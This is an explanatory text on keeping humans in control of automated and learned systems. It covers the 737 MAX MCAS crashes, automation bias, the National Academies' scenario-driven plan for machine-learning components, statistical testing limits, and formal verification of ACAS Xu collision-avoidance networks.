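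The same aircraft had developed the same fault on its previous flight and landed safely. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, reports that a third pilot, who happened to be travelling in the cockpit, recognised the problem. That pilot told the crew to use two cutout switches that disconnect the stabilizer's electric motor. Afterwards the captain wrote down the warnings but not the use of the switches, so the next crew did not learn of it.

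On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, the pilots found the cutout switches themselves. But the switches also disconnected the pilots' electric control of the stabilizer, and the aircraft was still set to fly nose-down, so they had to keep pulling back hard. The recorder data suggest that they had turned the power back on by about half a minute before impact. MCAS then pushed the nose down again.

The design allowed the pilots to stop or reverse MCAS at any time, so they had authority over it. They also had a means of intervention, which had worked on the earlier Lion Air flight, but using it late left them with a heavy manual task.

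They had much poorer information. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Shneiderman thinks it did so because the designers believed MCAS could not fail. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure also describes a plan to downplay MCAS and a commercial goal of limiting the training pilots would need. Boeing told airlines about MCAS after the first crash, so the second crew's situation was different, but both crews faced confusing signals. The false reading also set off the stick shaker, which warns of a stall by vibrating the control column, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed.

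The pilots also had little time. Under US guidance, manufacturers were to assume that pilots would act immediately to relieve unusual forces on the controls. Boeing relied on this assumption when it classified an unintended activation of MCAS as "major", which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". Boeing checked the assumption with pilots in a simulator, but the NTSB found that the simulator only moved the stabilizer and did not reproduce the failed sensor. Those pilots had none of the other alarms to deal with, so their task was easier than the real one.

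The pilots' competence is more controversial. The earlier crew's success shows that recovery was possible, and some commentators blamed the pilots who crashed. But according to the House report, both Lion Air pilots had more than 4,000 hours on 737s and the Ethiopian captain had about 5,500, although the Ethiopian first officer had only 207. General flying experience does not give pilots practice with this particular failure, and a designer cannot count on a spare pilot in the cockpit. It is reasonable to conclude that better-prepared crews might have survived, and that Boeing had done little to prepare them.

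MCAS also fails the philosophers' conditions. It responded to a sensor's reading whether or not the wing was at a dangerous angle, so it did not track the angle itself. Comparing the two sensors would have exposed the fault. Responsibility was split, much as in the weapons example, between engineers who knew about MCAS and pilots who had to deal with it.

Learned components make it harder to give operators the information they need. *Transitioning to human interaction with AI systems* (Xu, Dainoff and colleagues, 2021) contrasts conventional automation, which follows fixed rules and gives predictable results, with AI systems that can produce results nobody expected. Boeing could have explained MCAS in a page of the manual, but no manufacturer can give a pilot a complete list of the conditions in which a neural network will go wrong.

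### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave reasons to doubt that informing and training supervisors properly, the remedy the 737 MAX might suggest, would be enough. She wrote mainly about chemical plants and similar industries, where computers had taken over routine control and operators watched in case something went wrong.

Lisanne Bainbridge observed in "Ironies of Automation" that designers automate because they regard people as unreliable, then leave people the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate. Skills fade without use, so a formerly expert operator who has spent years monitoring may handle the plant like a beginner. Operators also usually have to take over when something is already wrong, which requires more skill than normal operation. Operators who controlled plants by hand used to arrive 15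 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the process was doing, but a supervisor who has to step in suddenly has no such preparation.

Monitoring is difficult in itself. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Making them keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge also argued that operators have "an impossible task" if a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than they do, since they then have no good basis for judging which of its decisions to reject.

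In 2019 the philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues extended this argument to machine learning, putting more weight on the supervisor's attitude. When a system works nearly all the time, people start to assume it always will. They become complacent and stop checking, or they show automation bias and follow the system even against the evidence of their own senses. Zerilli and colleagues report that experts are about as susceptible as novices and that training does little to prevent either problem. A second supervisor may not help either, since people tend to make less effort when they share a task. The same tendencies worry researchers who study drivers of partly automated cars and clinicians who use diagnostic software.

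Supervisors do stay alert when a system is obviously unreliable. This leads to an uncomfortable result, which some invented numbers can show. Let e be the share of cases that the system gets wrong and c the share of those errors that its supervisor catches. Then:

harmful errors = e × (1 − c)

If a system makes errors in 10 percent of cases, its supervisor stays alert and might catch 95 percent of them, so 0.5 percent of cases end in a harmful error. If the error rate falls to 1 percent, the supervisor might become less attentive and catch only 20 percent of errors, which raises the rate of harmful errors to 0.8 percent. At an error rate of 0.1 percent, it no longer matters much whether anyone is checking, because at most 0.1 percent of cases can end in a harmful error.

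Zerilli and colleagues therefore argue that people should generally not use decision tools for high-stakes and safety-critical decisions unless the tools make considerably fewer errors than a proficient human expert. They allow exceptions for obviously imperfect tools that supply information a person lacks, but urge great caution even with these.

The threshold is the weak point in Zerilli and colleagues' argument, because they treat "better than human" and "near perfect" as roughly the same when the two can differ widely. In one of their own examples, software predicted US Supreme Court rulings with 75 percent accuracy, against 60 percent for a panel of legal experts, but was still wrong a quarter of the time. A tool like that could reduce total errors and still leave many for a complacent supervisor to miss. The relevant comparison is therefore between the person working alone and the person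 working with the tool, on the cases the tool will meet in use, and only a trial of the two together can settle it.

The psychological part of the argument is stronger, and it still applies to newer technology. Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, lists over-reliance, automation bias and the erosion of human skills among the problems of generative AI.

### Designs that keep the person active

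This is mainly an argument against giving a person nothing to do except watch, and it does not show that human control is impossible. Both Bainbridge and Zerilli's group propose alternatives to passive monitoring.

Zerilli and colleagues favour dividing a decision into parts, automating only those that software performs almost perfectly, and leaving the rest to people. Nobody then has to monitor the automated parts, and the person has work that holds their attention. When the person and the software can both do a task well, they can alternate, which keeps the person in practice. This is close to Shneiderman's shared control, with a strict limit on which parts are automated.

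Their example is a claims system that New Zealand's public accident insurer was about to introduce. A model trained on 12 million past claims approves simple ones, such as a cut that needed stitches, and passes complicated ones to staff. It cannot reject a claim, so its mistakes cost the insurer money but do not deprive an injured person of support. Safety engineers can use the same principle wherever one kind of action is harmless. For example, software could be allowed to stop a factory robot but not to restart it, which would be left to a person. An aircraft in flight has no equivalent harmless action, because it cannot simply stop.

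Another proposal is to plant errors to see whether the supervisor notices. Zerilli and colleagues find such "catch trials" promising, though they want more research. Bainbridge had warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. She mentioned a study in which people with a computer aid did worse because they still made the decisions themselves and had the extra work of checking. The evidence for holding people accountable is better. The psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues found in 2000 that participants showed less automation bias when they had to answer for their accuracy or overall performance. That result is not conclusive, and it provides little evidence about people who have stopped looking altogether.

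Bainbridge proposed several practical remedies. Operators should control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift, or practise on a simulator if that is unacceptable. Training should teach general strategies for solving problems, because nobody can simulate an unknown fault. Alarms should monitor for rare events. Automatic systems should "fail obviously", because a system that compensates for a growing fault can hide it until the operator can no longer correct it. She also pointed out that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training, because its operators get so little real experience.

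Shneiderman concedes that fading skills and wandering attention are still difficult problems for his approach. His time frames offer a partial answer. Engineers who review a week of near misses can study them at their own pace and change the design, which protects later flights but not those already under way.

In some failures, a person on the spot can do nothing useful. Bainbridge's example was a pressurised-water reactor, where certain faults develop within seconds. She wrote that the response to these faults has to be automatic and reliable, whatever it costs. If engineers cannot achieve that and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, they should not build the plant.

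## The US National Academies' plan for building learned components

When a fault develops too fast for anyone to correct, people's safety depends on how engineers built the system. The fullest current account of how to build such a system with learned components is a 2025 study from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science and engineering. George Pappas, an engineer at the University of Pennsylvania, chaired the committee that wrote it. The study describes the state of knowledge at the end of 2024. It covers machines that act in the physical world, such as automated vehicles, hospital robots and the power grid, but not chatbots.

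The committee wants safety engineers and machine learning researchers to change their habits. Pappas told a webinar that safety engineers restrict a system's domain until it performs well enough there, whereas machine learning researchers want models that work everywhere (Frueh, 2025, *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings*). Thomas Dietterich, a committee member and machine learning researcher at Oregon State University, added that his own field has mostly cared about average accuracy, while safety engineers worry about the worst case. The committee describes scenario-driven development as "one promising approach" to combining the two fields' methods.

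### Scenarios and their error targets

Engineers begin by dividing the operational domain into a catalogue of scenarios meant to be exhaustive. For a car, one scenario might be turning right across a pedestrian crossing and another joining an expressway, each with its own weather, parked vehicles and cyclists. The catalogue also includes deliberate attacks, such as stickers that make a road sign unreadable to a camera. A self-driving car needs a far longer catalogue than a warehouse robot does.

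*Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?* (Dietterich, 2025), a talk that expands on the committee's work, uses the example of an automated lorry on a freeway to show how a learned component's error target comes from an analysis of the whole vehicle. Another vehicle cuts in from the left, and the lorry could hit it, swerve into a third vehicle or leave the road. If society accepts one death in 100 million hours of driving, engineers choose precautions to meet that limit, such as a minimum following distance and slowing down when another vehicle overtakes. The following distance then determines how well the brakes must work, how fast the controller must respond and how accurately the learned component must perceive the vehicle ahead.

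The target error rate is also a compromise, because a lower rate requires more data and a higher one means engineers have to compensate elsewhere, for instance with radar or a lower speed.

Each scenario needs its own target because an average can hide a dangerous one. Suppose a pedestrian detector errs on 0.1 percent of daytime cases and 20 percent of night cases, and night makes up 5 percent of the total:

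average error = 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 20% ≈ 1.1%

A second detector might err on 1.5 percent of cases at any hour. The averages favour the first detector only while night makes up less than about 7 percent of cases:

| | Error by day | Error at night | Average, 5% night | Average, 40% night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First detector | 0.1% | 20% | 1.1% | 8.1% |
| Second detector | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% |

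A developer who compares only the averages on the original data will pick the detector that gets a fifth of night cases wrong. If the buyer drives mostly in a northern winter, its average error rises sevenfold with no change to the software. A target of, say, 2 percent error at night would have ruled out that detector from the start.

### Specifying the data and weighting the errors

The training examples serve as the specification of a learned component, so the National Academies want designers to specify the examples. For each scenario, designers write down how many examples they need and how these must vary, such as in the size, colour and speed of other vehicles. The car parts maker DENSO's proposal to agree on test conditions in advance has the same purpose, but the committee's plan also covers training data and the amount of data needed.

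Designers estimate the amount from a learning curve. They collect a small sample, train on growing portions of it and plot the error against the number of examples m. Such curves often follow a simple law, which can be written as:

E(m) = a × m^(−b) + c

Here a and b describe how fast the error falls, and c is a floor that more data cannot lower. In an invented case where b is 0.5 and c is zero, quadrupling the data halves the error. If 10,000 images give an error of 8 percent, 40,000 give 4 percent and 640,000 give 1 percent. Reaching one error in a billion would take about 64 billion billion images. Designers can therefore also use the curve to decide when to stop collecting data and add another sensor.

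The floor comes from what the committee calls aleatoric uncertainty, which can be caused by noisy sensors, wrong labels or a pedestrian hidden behind a van. If the curve is still falling, more data will help. If it has flattened well above the target, engineers need better cameras or more careful labelling, though some of the uncertainty will always remain.

Training then has to reflect the harm that errors cause. Let pₛ be the share of cases in scenario s, Rₛ(h) the error rate of model h there, and wₛ a weight for how much harm an error does. Developers look for the h that minimises

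Σₛ wₛ × pₛ × Rₛ(h)

If every weight is 1, this is the ordinary average. Counting night errors double reverses the ranking of the two detectors: the first scores about 2.1 and the second about 1.6. Choosing the weights is a value judgement, like choosing a tolerable level of risk. Weighting only influences training and cannot guarantee that the model meets any target, so testers still have to check each scenario separately.

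### Calibrated uncertainty

A car that cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead can slow down, move closer and turn up its headlights. It can do this only if its software has a reliable measure of its own uncertainty. Engineers call a component calibrated if its stated probabilities match the frequency with which it is right:

Pr(prediction is right | stated probability is p) = p

If the software assigns a probability of 0.99 to a set of places where a pedestrian may be heading, the set must include the pedestrian's actual destination 99 percent of the time.

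Neural networks often need correcting to achieve this. One of the methods that the National Academies list, temperature scaling, divides the network's raw scores zₖ for the possible answers by a single number T before converting them into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

A T above 1 makes the network's predictions less confident. Engineers choose T using fresh examples, so that the probabilities match what happened. They need few examples because they are fitting only one number. A car can keep adjusting T while it drives, because its sensors show within seconds where the pedestrian went. For more complex predictions, such as the paths of everyone at a junction, there is no general method, so engineers improvise.

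An overall calibration figure, like an overall accuracy figure, can hide poor performance in one scenario. If the pedestrian's true destination falls within the set in every daytime case but in only 80 percent of night cases, the overall figure is 0.95 × 100% + 0.05 × 80% = 99%, which matches the stated figure. The committee therefore wants testers to check calibration scenario by scenario. The examples must also resemble real use, because a shift in conditions can make the stated uncertainty wrong when it matters most.

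### Detectors for the unfamiliar

Calibration helps with familiar kinds of input. For other inputs, the committee adds a novelty detector to each learned component to raise an alarm when an input is too unfamiliar to process reliably. It also adds a detector at the system level to check whether the system has left its operational domain.

To train the domain detector, designers collect examples of all the ways of leaving the domain, to "surround" it. For a car approved for dry freeways by day, these would include dusk, fog and exit ramps. The designers then have to choose a threshold that catches essentially every departure without often making the car pull over when it is still within the domain.

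Detecting novelty is harder to test because once engineers have pictures of a new kind of vehicle, they will want to train on them, and then the vehicle is no longer new to the system. Engineers usually compromise by keeping some known kinds of object out of training and counting how many of those objects the detector flags as new.

In one such experiment, Dietterich and a colleague trained a network on six classes of small photographs and then showed it four other classes. The network represents each image as a point in a 384-dimensional space. During training, the points for the six known classes had moved outward from the centre into clusters. Most images from the new classes stayed near the centre, where a detector could pick them out, but many landed inside the clusters of known classes. A detector that uses only these points cannot distinguish those images from familiar ones.

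Training on far more varied pictures helps a network detect novel objects. A network trained on many kinds of wheels, boards and riders is more likely to represent a one-wheeled electric skateboard differently from familiar objects. Dietterich reports major improvements from large vision models but concludes that no method can guarantee that it will detect all novelty.

### Tests by a separate team

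The committee wants a separate team to verify and validate the system, with its own data requirements and data. Because the team starts again from the operational domain, it may notice gaps in the developers' data, such as a lack of stop signs in snow, that a test set split off from that data would share.

The team also checks whether the model relies on shortcuts by changing the backgrounds of test images, such as putting a bear on grass, and seeing whether the answer changes. It runs attacks designed to fool the model and measures how well both kinds of detector perform on examples that the developers never used.

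The committee also suggests that several teams write the requirements independently, and regards close agreement between the teams as an important sign that the requirements are valid. Such agreement is good evidence that the teams were not careless, but engineers with the same education and driving experience may all leave out the same scenario.

### How much a clean test record proves

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers who have seen such a clean run can look for the value of p at which it would have had only a 5 percent chance of happening:

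(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a component passes all n tests, testers can say with 95 percent confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/n. At any higher rate, it would have had less than a 5 percent chance of passing them all.

To show that a detector errs on fewer than 0.1 percent of night cases, a team needs about 3,000 night cases without an error. If only 5 percent of randomly drawn cases came from night, the team would have to collect about 60,000 cases in total. A scenario catalogue avoids the extra collection because the team can go out at night and collect the cases it needs. But a catalogue of 1,000 scenarios, each with the same target, would need about three million test cases, all handled correctly.

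Deaths on the road are far rarer. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, started from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a developer would need 3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles, without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years. (Driverless taxi fleets have since grown well beyond 100 cars, but they built up most of their mileage in service.)

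Real cars will have some fatal crashes, which makes the task harder. To estimate the death rate to within 20 percent, testers would have to observe about (1.96 / 0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths. At the human rate, that takes 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without an injury could support a claim about the injury rate. Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety" and need other kinds of evidence too.

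The calculation also assumes that the car and its surroundings stay the same throughout the test. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post to a system safety mailing list, agrees with an engineer who says this is normally wrong, but finds the calculation useful because it exposes claims that rest on far too little driving. The post also objects that Kalra and Paddock ignore everything engineers knew before the test. Its writer, also an engineer, has worked with colleagues on a version that includes this knowledge.

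Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose engineering evidence makes people 90 percent sure that a car causes one death per 100 million miles, and the only alternative is that it causes ten. The safer car would have a 74 percent chance of driving 30 million miles without a death, and the more dangerous one a 5 percent chance. After 30 million miles without a death, people could be over 99 percent sure that they have the safer car. That is about a ninth of Kalra and Paddock's distance, but the shorter distance depends entirely on the initial 90 percent, which somebody has to justify. The example also makes the result easier to reach by excluding cases in between, such as a car that causes two deaths per 100 million miles.

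### Looking for rare failures in simulation

Simulation can supply some of the missing evidence. Dietterich describes AdvSim, a tool by Wang and colleagues that starts from a recorded drive and alters how one or more of the other vehicles accelerate and turn. It then recreates what the car's laser scanner would have picked up, runs the driving software and scores the result for collisions, broken traffic laws and discomfort. It repeats this many times and keeps the worst case. The altered drives produced 376 percent more collisions than the originals. After the developers retrained the software with these cases included, it collided in 17.7 percent of them. These figures don't directly measure safety on ordinary roads, because the tool deliberately searches for situations the software handles badly.

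To get from such searches to a realistic failure rate, engineers correct for how unusual each case is. Let P(s) be the probability of situation s in normal operation and Q(s) its probability in a simulation that favours dangerous situations. Then:

estimated failure rate = (1/n) × Σ P(s)/Q(s), summed over the simulated runs that failed

In a study of runway-detection software, 0.6 percent of randomly drawn situations made the software fail. With a guided search, 57.2 percent did, and correcting for the search's focus on failures gave an estimated failure rate of 0.58 percent. The guided search therefore produces nearly the same estimate as random sampling and gives engineers far more failures to learn from. Its weak points are the simulator and P(s), the probability assigned to each situation. If nobody thought to include a situation, the method treats it as impossible.

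### Assumptions that nobody can check before release

The committee acknowledges that its own plan has the same weakness. Testers can measure how often a novelty detector catches the unfamiliar objects they held back, but this predicts its performance on the road only if those objects are representative of the ones it will meet later. The committee says nobody can test this assumption before deployment. Its formal finding also covers domain detectors, although the committee thinks independent teams can make it easier to ensure that the tests for those are representative.

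Detector failures affect other components too, because every error rate in the plan holds only inside the operational domain and for familiar inputs. The detectors are supposed to signal when those conditions no longer hold. If one misses something, the car carries on using error estimates that do not apply, possibly with high confidence.

It also conflicts with the committee's position that manufacturers should demonstrate that a system is sufficiently safe before it goes into broad use, whereas regulators now often investigate after an accident. A manufacturer cannot fully meet this standard if part of the evidence can only come from use. The committee even considers the common arrangement in medical imaging, in which software advises a doctor who remains responsible, generally out of line with safety-critical practice, which should assure safety without relying on a person to step in.

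The word "broad" leaves room for a company to release a system in a few places first, with large safety margins, and expand as evidence comes in. The committee's other proposals fit this reading. Makers would report crashes and near misses to an independent, publicly funded body, and regulators would force upgrades that remove the causes. Engineers would also check detailed simulations of the system and its surroundings against physical test sites. These measures would expose false assumptions sooner. The first people to encounter a new hazard would still bear some risk, and the safety margins would have to protect them.

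### Safety as continual redesign

The committee calls the plan's last step an "outer loop". Engineers collect the novelties that turn up in use, gather more data on them, retrain the component and test it again. In this loop, the people who control the system are mostly engineers, managers and regulators, who work over weeks and months.

Following Leveson's view of safety as a control problem, Dietterich treats new hazards, budget cuts and staff losses as disturbances that an organisation has to detect and correct for. He proposes that organisations track how many anomalies and near misses they detect, because these reveal new ways of failing before anyone gets hurt. Managers would have to interpret these counts carefully, since a count could fall because the system has become safer or because the organisation has become worse at detecting problems.

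Some near misses are easy to record, such as hard braking or passing too close to a wall. Others do not appear in the car's log. If a car must stay two metres from pedestrians and one of them jumps out of its way, the log shows only that the car kept its distance. To recognise the danger, software would have to work out what would have happened if the pedestrian had not moved.

Dietterich also thinks that design should never end. Engineers trim a product's cost and weight until it can only just cope with known hazards, which leaves little margin for unknown ones. He therefore wants companies to keep the whole design process "on standby", including rejected alternatives, so that they can resume it when something unexpected happens. AI tools might help diagnose faults and make small repairs, such as marking a new danger area for the route planner.

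Frequent redesign makes the 3/n rule harder to apply, because a clean test record covers only the version tested and retraining produces a different model. The National Academies warn that small changes to data or settings can have very large effects on behaviour. A company that retrains every month therefore cannot simply add together the miles driven by each version. The scenario catalogue helps because engineers can rerun all of its tests on each version and add a scenario for every new failure. They would still need to argue that the old road evidence applies to the new model.

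### Whether anyone has tried the whole plan

Neither the Academies nor Dietterich reports a trial of the full sequence, from catalogue to redesign. Parts of it are already in use. For example, a United Nations regulation on automatic lane keeping requires a car to pass a standard set of scenarios before approval. But the committee lists ten research gaps, which cover nearly every step. It found few public data sets for safety-critical uses and called the evaluation of whole systems in their real surroundings "largely a green field".

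Some pieces were still ideas in 2025. One is a check on how a model f behaves between its training examples. For two neighbouring examples x₁ and x₂, engineers would compute the largest gap between the model's output and a straight line:

max over α from 0 to 1 of | f(αx₁ + (1 − α)x₂) − [αf(x₁) + (1 − α)f(x₂)] |

If a car brakes hard for an obstacle 20 metres away and gently for one at 40 metres, it should brake moderately at 30. A large departure from this would show engineers where to collect another example. The check would need adjusting where the right response jumps, as when a traffic light changes. In an April 2025 version of his talk, Dietterich suggested both this check and detecting hidden near misses as doctoral thesis topics. In the abstract for a May 2026 version, published by Princeton University, he still saw many research challenges in building the simulators, collecting the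 data, verifying the models and estimating the probability of harm.

A fair trial would give two teams the same budget to build the same component, one with scenario-driven development and one with ordinary methods, and compare the components' failures over several years of use. It would be expensive and would have to count near misses, because deaths would be too rare to show a difference between the teams. Without such a trial, the case for the plan is that each step addresses a known way for learned components to fail. That is a good reason to adopt the cheaper steps now, such as reporting errors by scenario and having a separate team collect the test data, but a regulator cannot conclude from it how much safer a product becomes when its maker follows all the steps.

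## Aircraft collision avoidance: writing the rules down and proving them

The National Academies' plan relies on scenario catalogues and novelty detectors because nobody can list everything a camera will see on a public road. Avoiding other aircraft is much easier to describe. ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for drones, takes in seven numbers about an encounter and picks one of five instructions. Engineers can therefore write down much of what it must do, and researchers can prove that a neural network does it.

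### Seven numbers and five instructions

Regulators require a collision avoidance system called TCAS on all large commercial aircraft. Engineers have been developing a newer system, ACAS X, which has a version for unmanned aircraft called ACAS Xu. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes how ACAS Xu works. Its inputs are the distance to the other aircraft (the "intruder"), the angle to it, its relative heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The system scores five possible advisories and issues the one with the lowest score. The advisories are "clear of conflict", a weak left or right turn at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong left or right turn at 3 degrees per second.

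ACAS Xu began as a lookup table. Engineers modelled an encounter as a series of decisions under uncertainty, then computed which advisories would best prevent collisions without too many needless alerts. The table took up more than 2 gigabytes, which was a concern for certified aircraft hardware. Researchers therefore trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce the table's scores, one for each combination of the previous advisory and a value for the time until the loss of vertical separation. Together the networks take up less than 3 megabytes. They also interpolate smoothly between the table's entries, which sometimes makes them perform better than the table.

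Specification works so well here in large part because of the table. Developers can look up a target score for as many training inputs as they like, without paying anyone to label photographs, and can compare the finished network with the table. The table is still limited by the accuracy of its model of how aircraft move.

Katz and colleagues call the networks an "early prototype", and there is no public evidence that any operator has used them in service. They matter mainly as a test case for proof methods.

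### What a written property looks like

Engineers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Even if all of them had gone well, the 3/n rule would put the failure rate below about two in a million, and only for encounters like the simulated ones. Katz and colleagues wanted to rule out certain errors altogether.

To do this, they wrote properties with a condition on the inputs and a requirement on the outputs. One of them has this form:

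if ρ ≥ a, v_own ≥ b and v_int ≤ c, then score(clear of conflict) ≤ d

Here ρ is the distance to the intruder, v_own and v_int are the speeds of the drone and the intruder, and a, b, c and d are fixed numbers. The formula requires a good score for "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far away and much slower than the drone. Another property requires a strong right turn when an intruder is near and approaching from the left. Each property covers infinitely many encounters, since distances and speeds can take any value in a range.

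Such properties are possible because distance and speed, unlike pixels, already mean something to an engineer.

### A proof on a network with two units

A tiny network is enough to show how the proofs work. The ACAS Xu networks consist of units called ReLUs, which leave a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into zero:

ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

Take a network with one input x, anywhere between −1 and 1, and the output

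y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

Suppose the specification requires y ≤ 1.5. A tester could try a thousand values of x and find no violation, but the values between them would still be untested.

The simplest kind of proof tracks the range of possible values through the network. Both x and −x lie between −1 and 1, so each ReLU outputs a value between 0 and 1, and therefore y ≤ 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property, because it allows both ReLUs to output 1 together, which would require x to be 1 and −1 at the same time.

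Splitting on the sign of x gets rid of this impossible combination:

- If x ≥ 0, then ReLU(−x) = 0, so y = x ≤ 1.
- If x ≤ 0, then ReLU(x) = 0, so y = −x ≤ 1.

Every x falls under one of the two cases, so y ≤ 1 always holds and the network meets its specification.

Every unit can double the number of cases to check. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs in six layers, which could mean 2³⁰⁰ cases, a number with 91 digits. Katz and colleagues' program, Reluplex, avoids most of them. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for solving systems of linear inequalities, to search for an input that would violate the property. It lets some ReLUs have inconsistent values, repairs them one at a time, and splits a unit into its two cases only after five repairs. Each split also narrows the possible values of other units, and splitting about 10 percent of them was often enough to settle the rest.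 Any violating input the search finds is a counterexample engineers can inspect, and ruling out every possibility proves that the property holds.

Newer programs can often avoid splitting by using better bounds. For z between −1 and 1, the graph of ReLU(z) never rises above the straight line (z + 1)/2. In the toy network this gives

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2 = 1

which proves the property in one step. The lines work better than plain ranges because they keep track of the fact that both units depend on the same x. In bigger networks the slack in such bounds builds up from layer to layer, so the programs still have to split.

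Katz and colleagues also proved that the general problem is NP-complete. They did this by turning a well-known logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. The puzzle asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a whole list of conditions, each of the form "this or that or the other". With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can check one condition:

y = 1 − ReLU(1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

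The result is 1 if at least one of the three terms is true and 0 if none is. For n conditions, the results add up to n exactly when all the conditions are satisfied. So a method that quickly verified every network would also quickly solve every such puzzle, along with thousands of other hard problems. Nobody knows a method guaranteed to solve them in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. But this concerns the worst case, and a particular network can be easy to verify.

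### What held and what failed

Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, some on most of the 45 networks and some on only one.

| Property | Networks checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder distant and much slower: "clear of conflict" scores below a set threshold | 45 | Proved for 41; 4 ran out of time |
| Similar conditions: "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 36 | Proved for 1; failed for 35 |
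| Intruder directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | 42 for each | Proved for all |
| Consistent advice in one particular region (six properties) | 1 for each | 4 proved; 1 failed; 1 ran out of time |

That makes 130 proofs, 36 failures and 5 unresolved cases. Some results took a long time, including 50 hours for one property of a single network. On eight much simpler test problems, the best general-purpose solver solved three within the four-hour limit, and Reluplex solved all eight.

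The failures led to different responses. In the single-network case, Reluplex found an encounter in which the network disagreed with the lookup table. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the team planned to retrain the network. For the 35 networks, the researchers decided that the behaviour was acceptable and the property was too strict. The networks tend to repeat their previous advisory, so after advising a turn they may continue to do so even though the intruder is far away.

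A proof is a form of verification, so it cannot show that the specification was right. Writing the property down still helped, because it exposed the disagreement and somebody had to decide what the drone should do. But a team that rewrites each requirement its network fails will end up with a perfect record without making the drone any safer, so someone other than the developers should approve such changes.

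Katz and colleagues also tested one network's robustness to small changes in five sample inputs. For three of the inputs, they proved that no change up to the largest size they tried would alter the advisory. For the other two, Reluplex found a change that did. They could prove robustness for all inputs at once only on small networks.

### How far the tools have come

Researchers have since turned these networks and properties into a standard test, which is now easy. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on a contest among 13 programs held that July. The ACAS Xu part had 186 questions, with a limit of 116 seconds each. Three programs answered all of them, including the five questions that Reluplex could not. The property held in 139 questions and failed in 47. The contest uses the original networks,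 including their faults. The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, took less than three seconds on most questions, although it could also use a graphics processor.

A team that retrains an ACAS Xu network can check all its properties again within minutes, whereas road miles driven by one version of a car's software are weak evidence about the next version.

In the main part of the contest, α,β-CROWN answered 3,164 of 3,373 questions. Size alone did not stop it, since it answered all 18 questions about an image classifier with 138 million parameters, compared with about 13,000 in an ACAS Xu network. Seven programs answered all 62 questions about three networks from Collins Aerospace that estimate how much longer an aircraft component will last.

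Other results were much weaker. The winner settled 38 of 60 questions about image classifiers, a set chosen to include many hard cases. On networks that recognise German road signs, it found counterexamples for 36 of 45 properties, and no program proved any of the 45. In a test based on a popular object detector, 66 of 72 properties were proved, but the researchers had replaced most of the detector with a much smaller network and shrunk the pictures to 52 by 52 pixels.

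These image questions also all concern robustness, which is a much weaker requirement than recognising road signs correctly. Faster programs will not make it possible to verify recognition, because there is no specification of it to check against.

### Checking the checkers

Anyone can easily check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a program's report that no counterexample exists is much harder to check. Eight of the 13 programs gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect. The winner gave one such answer, and a program called NeuralSAT gave 94.

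Some mistakes may also go unnoticed. On 200 questions about vision transformers, a type of image network, the contest's winner proved 123 properties. ACT, a program that came tenth overall and gave ten incorrect answers on other questions, reported that all 200 hold. It got full marks because, under the contest's rules, such an answer stands unless a rival produces a counterexample. The people who set the questions had already removed most cases with known counterexamples, and they warn that this test may not expose faulty programs. However, ACT may have a better method for these networks.

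The runner-up, Vibecheck, raises a similar question. Researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool. It settled 3,108 questions with no answer counted as incorrect. That is an excellent record, but proofs were supposed to provide stronger evidence than good test results. The organisers eventually want to require each program to output a proof that others can check. This would suit aviation well, since a program that only checks proofs can be much simpler than one that finds them.

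### From a network to an aircraft

The ten ACAS Xu properties restrict single advisories, and none mentions a collision. Whether a collision happens depends on a sequence of advisories, how quickly the drone turns and what the intruder does. Each advisory also helps determine which of the 45 networks produces the next one. Katz and colleagues suggested combining their proofs with a separate method that looks for regions where following the advisories cannot lead to a collision.

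Some of the contest's newer questions move in this direction by building the machine's motion into the network under test. One set tests whether a controlled system that starts out safe will stay safe. The winner settled all 12 cases, and the property held in six. These systems are small, though, with only two to six numbers describing their state. Another set concerns the stability of a small drone, and the winner settled all 80 cases. For this set, the researchers had replaced the drone's physics with a small neural network trained to imitate it in two dimensions, so the proofs apply only to that approximation.

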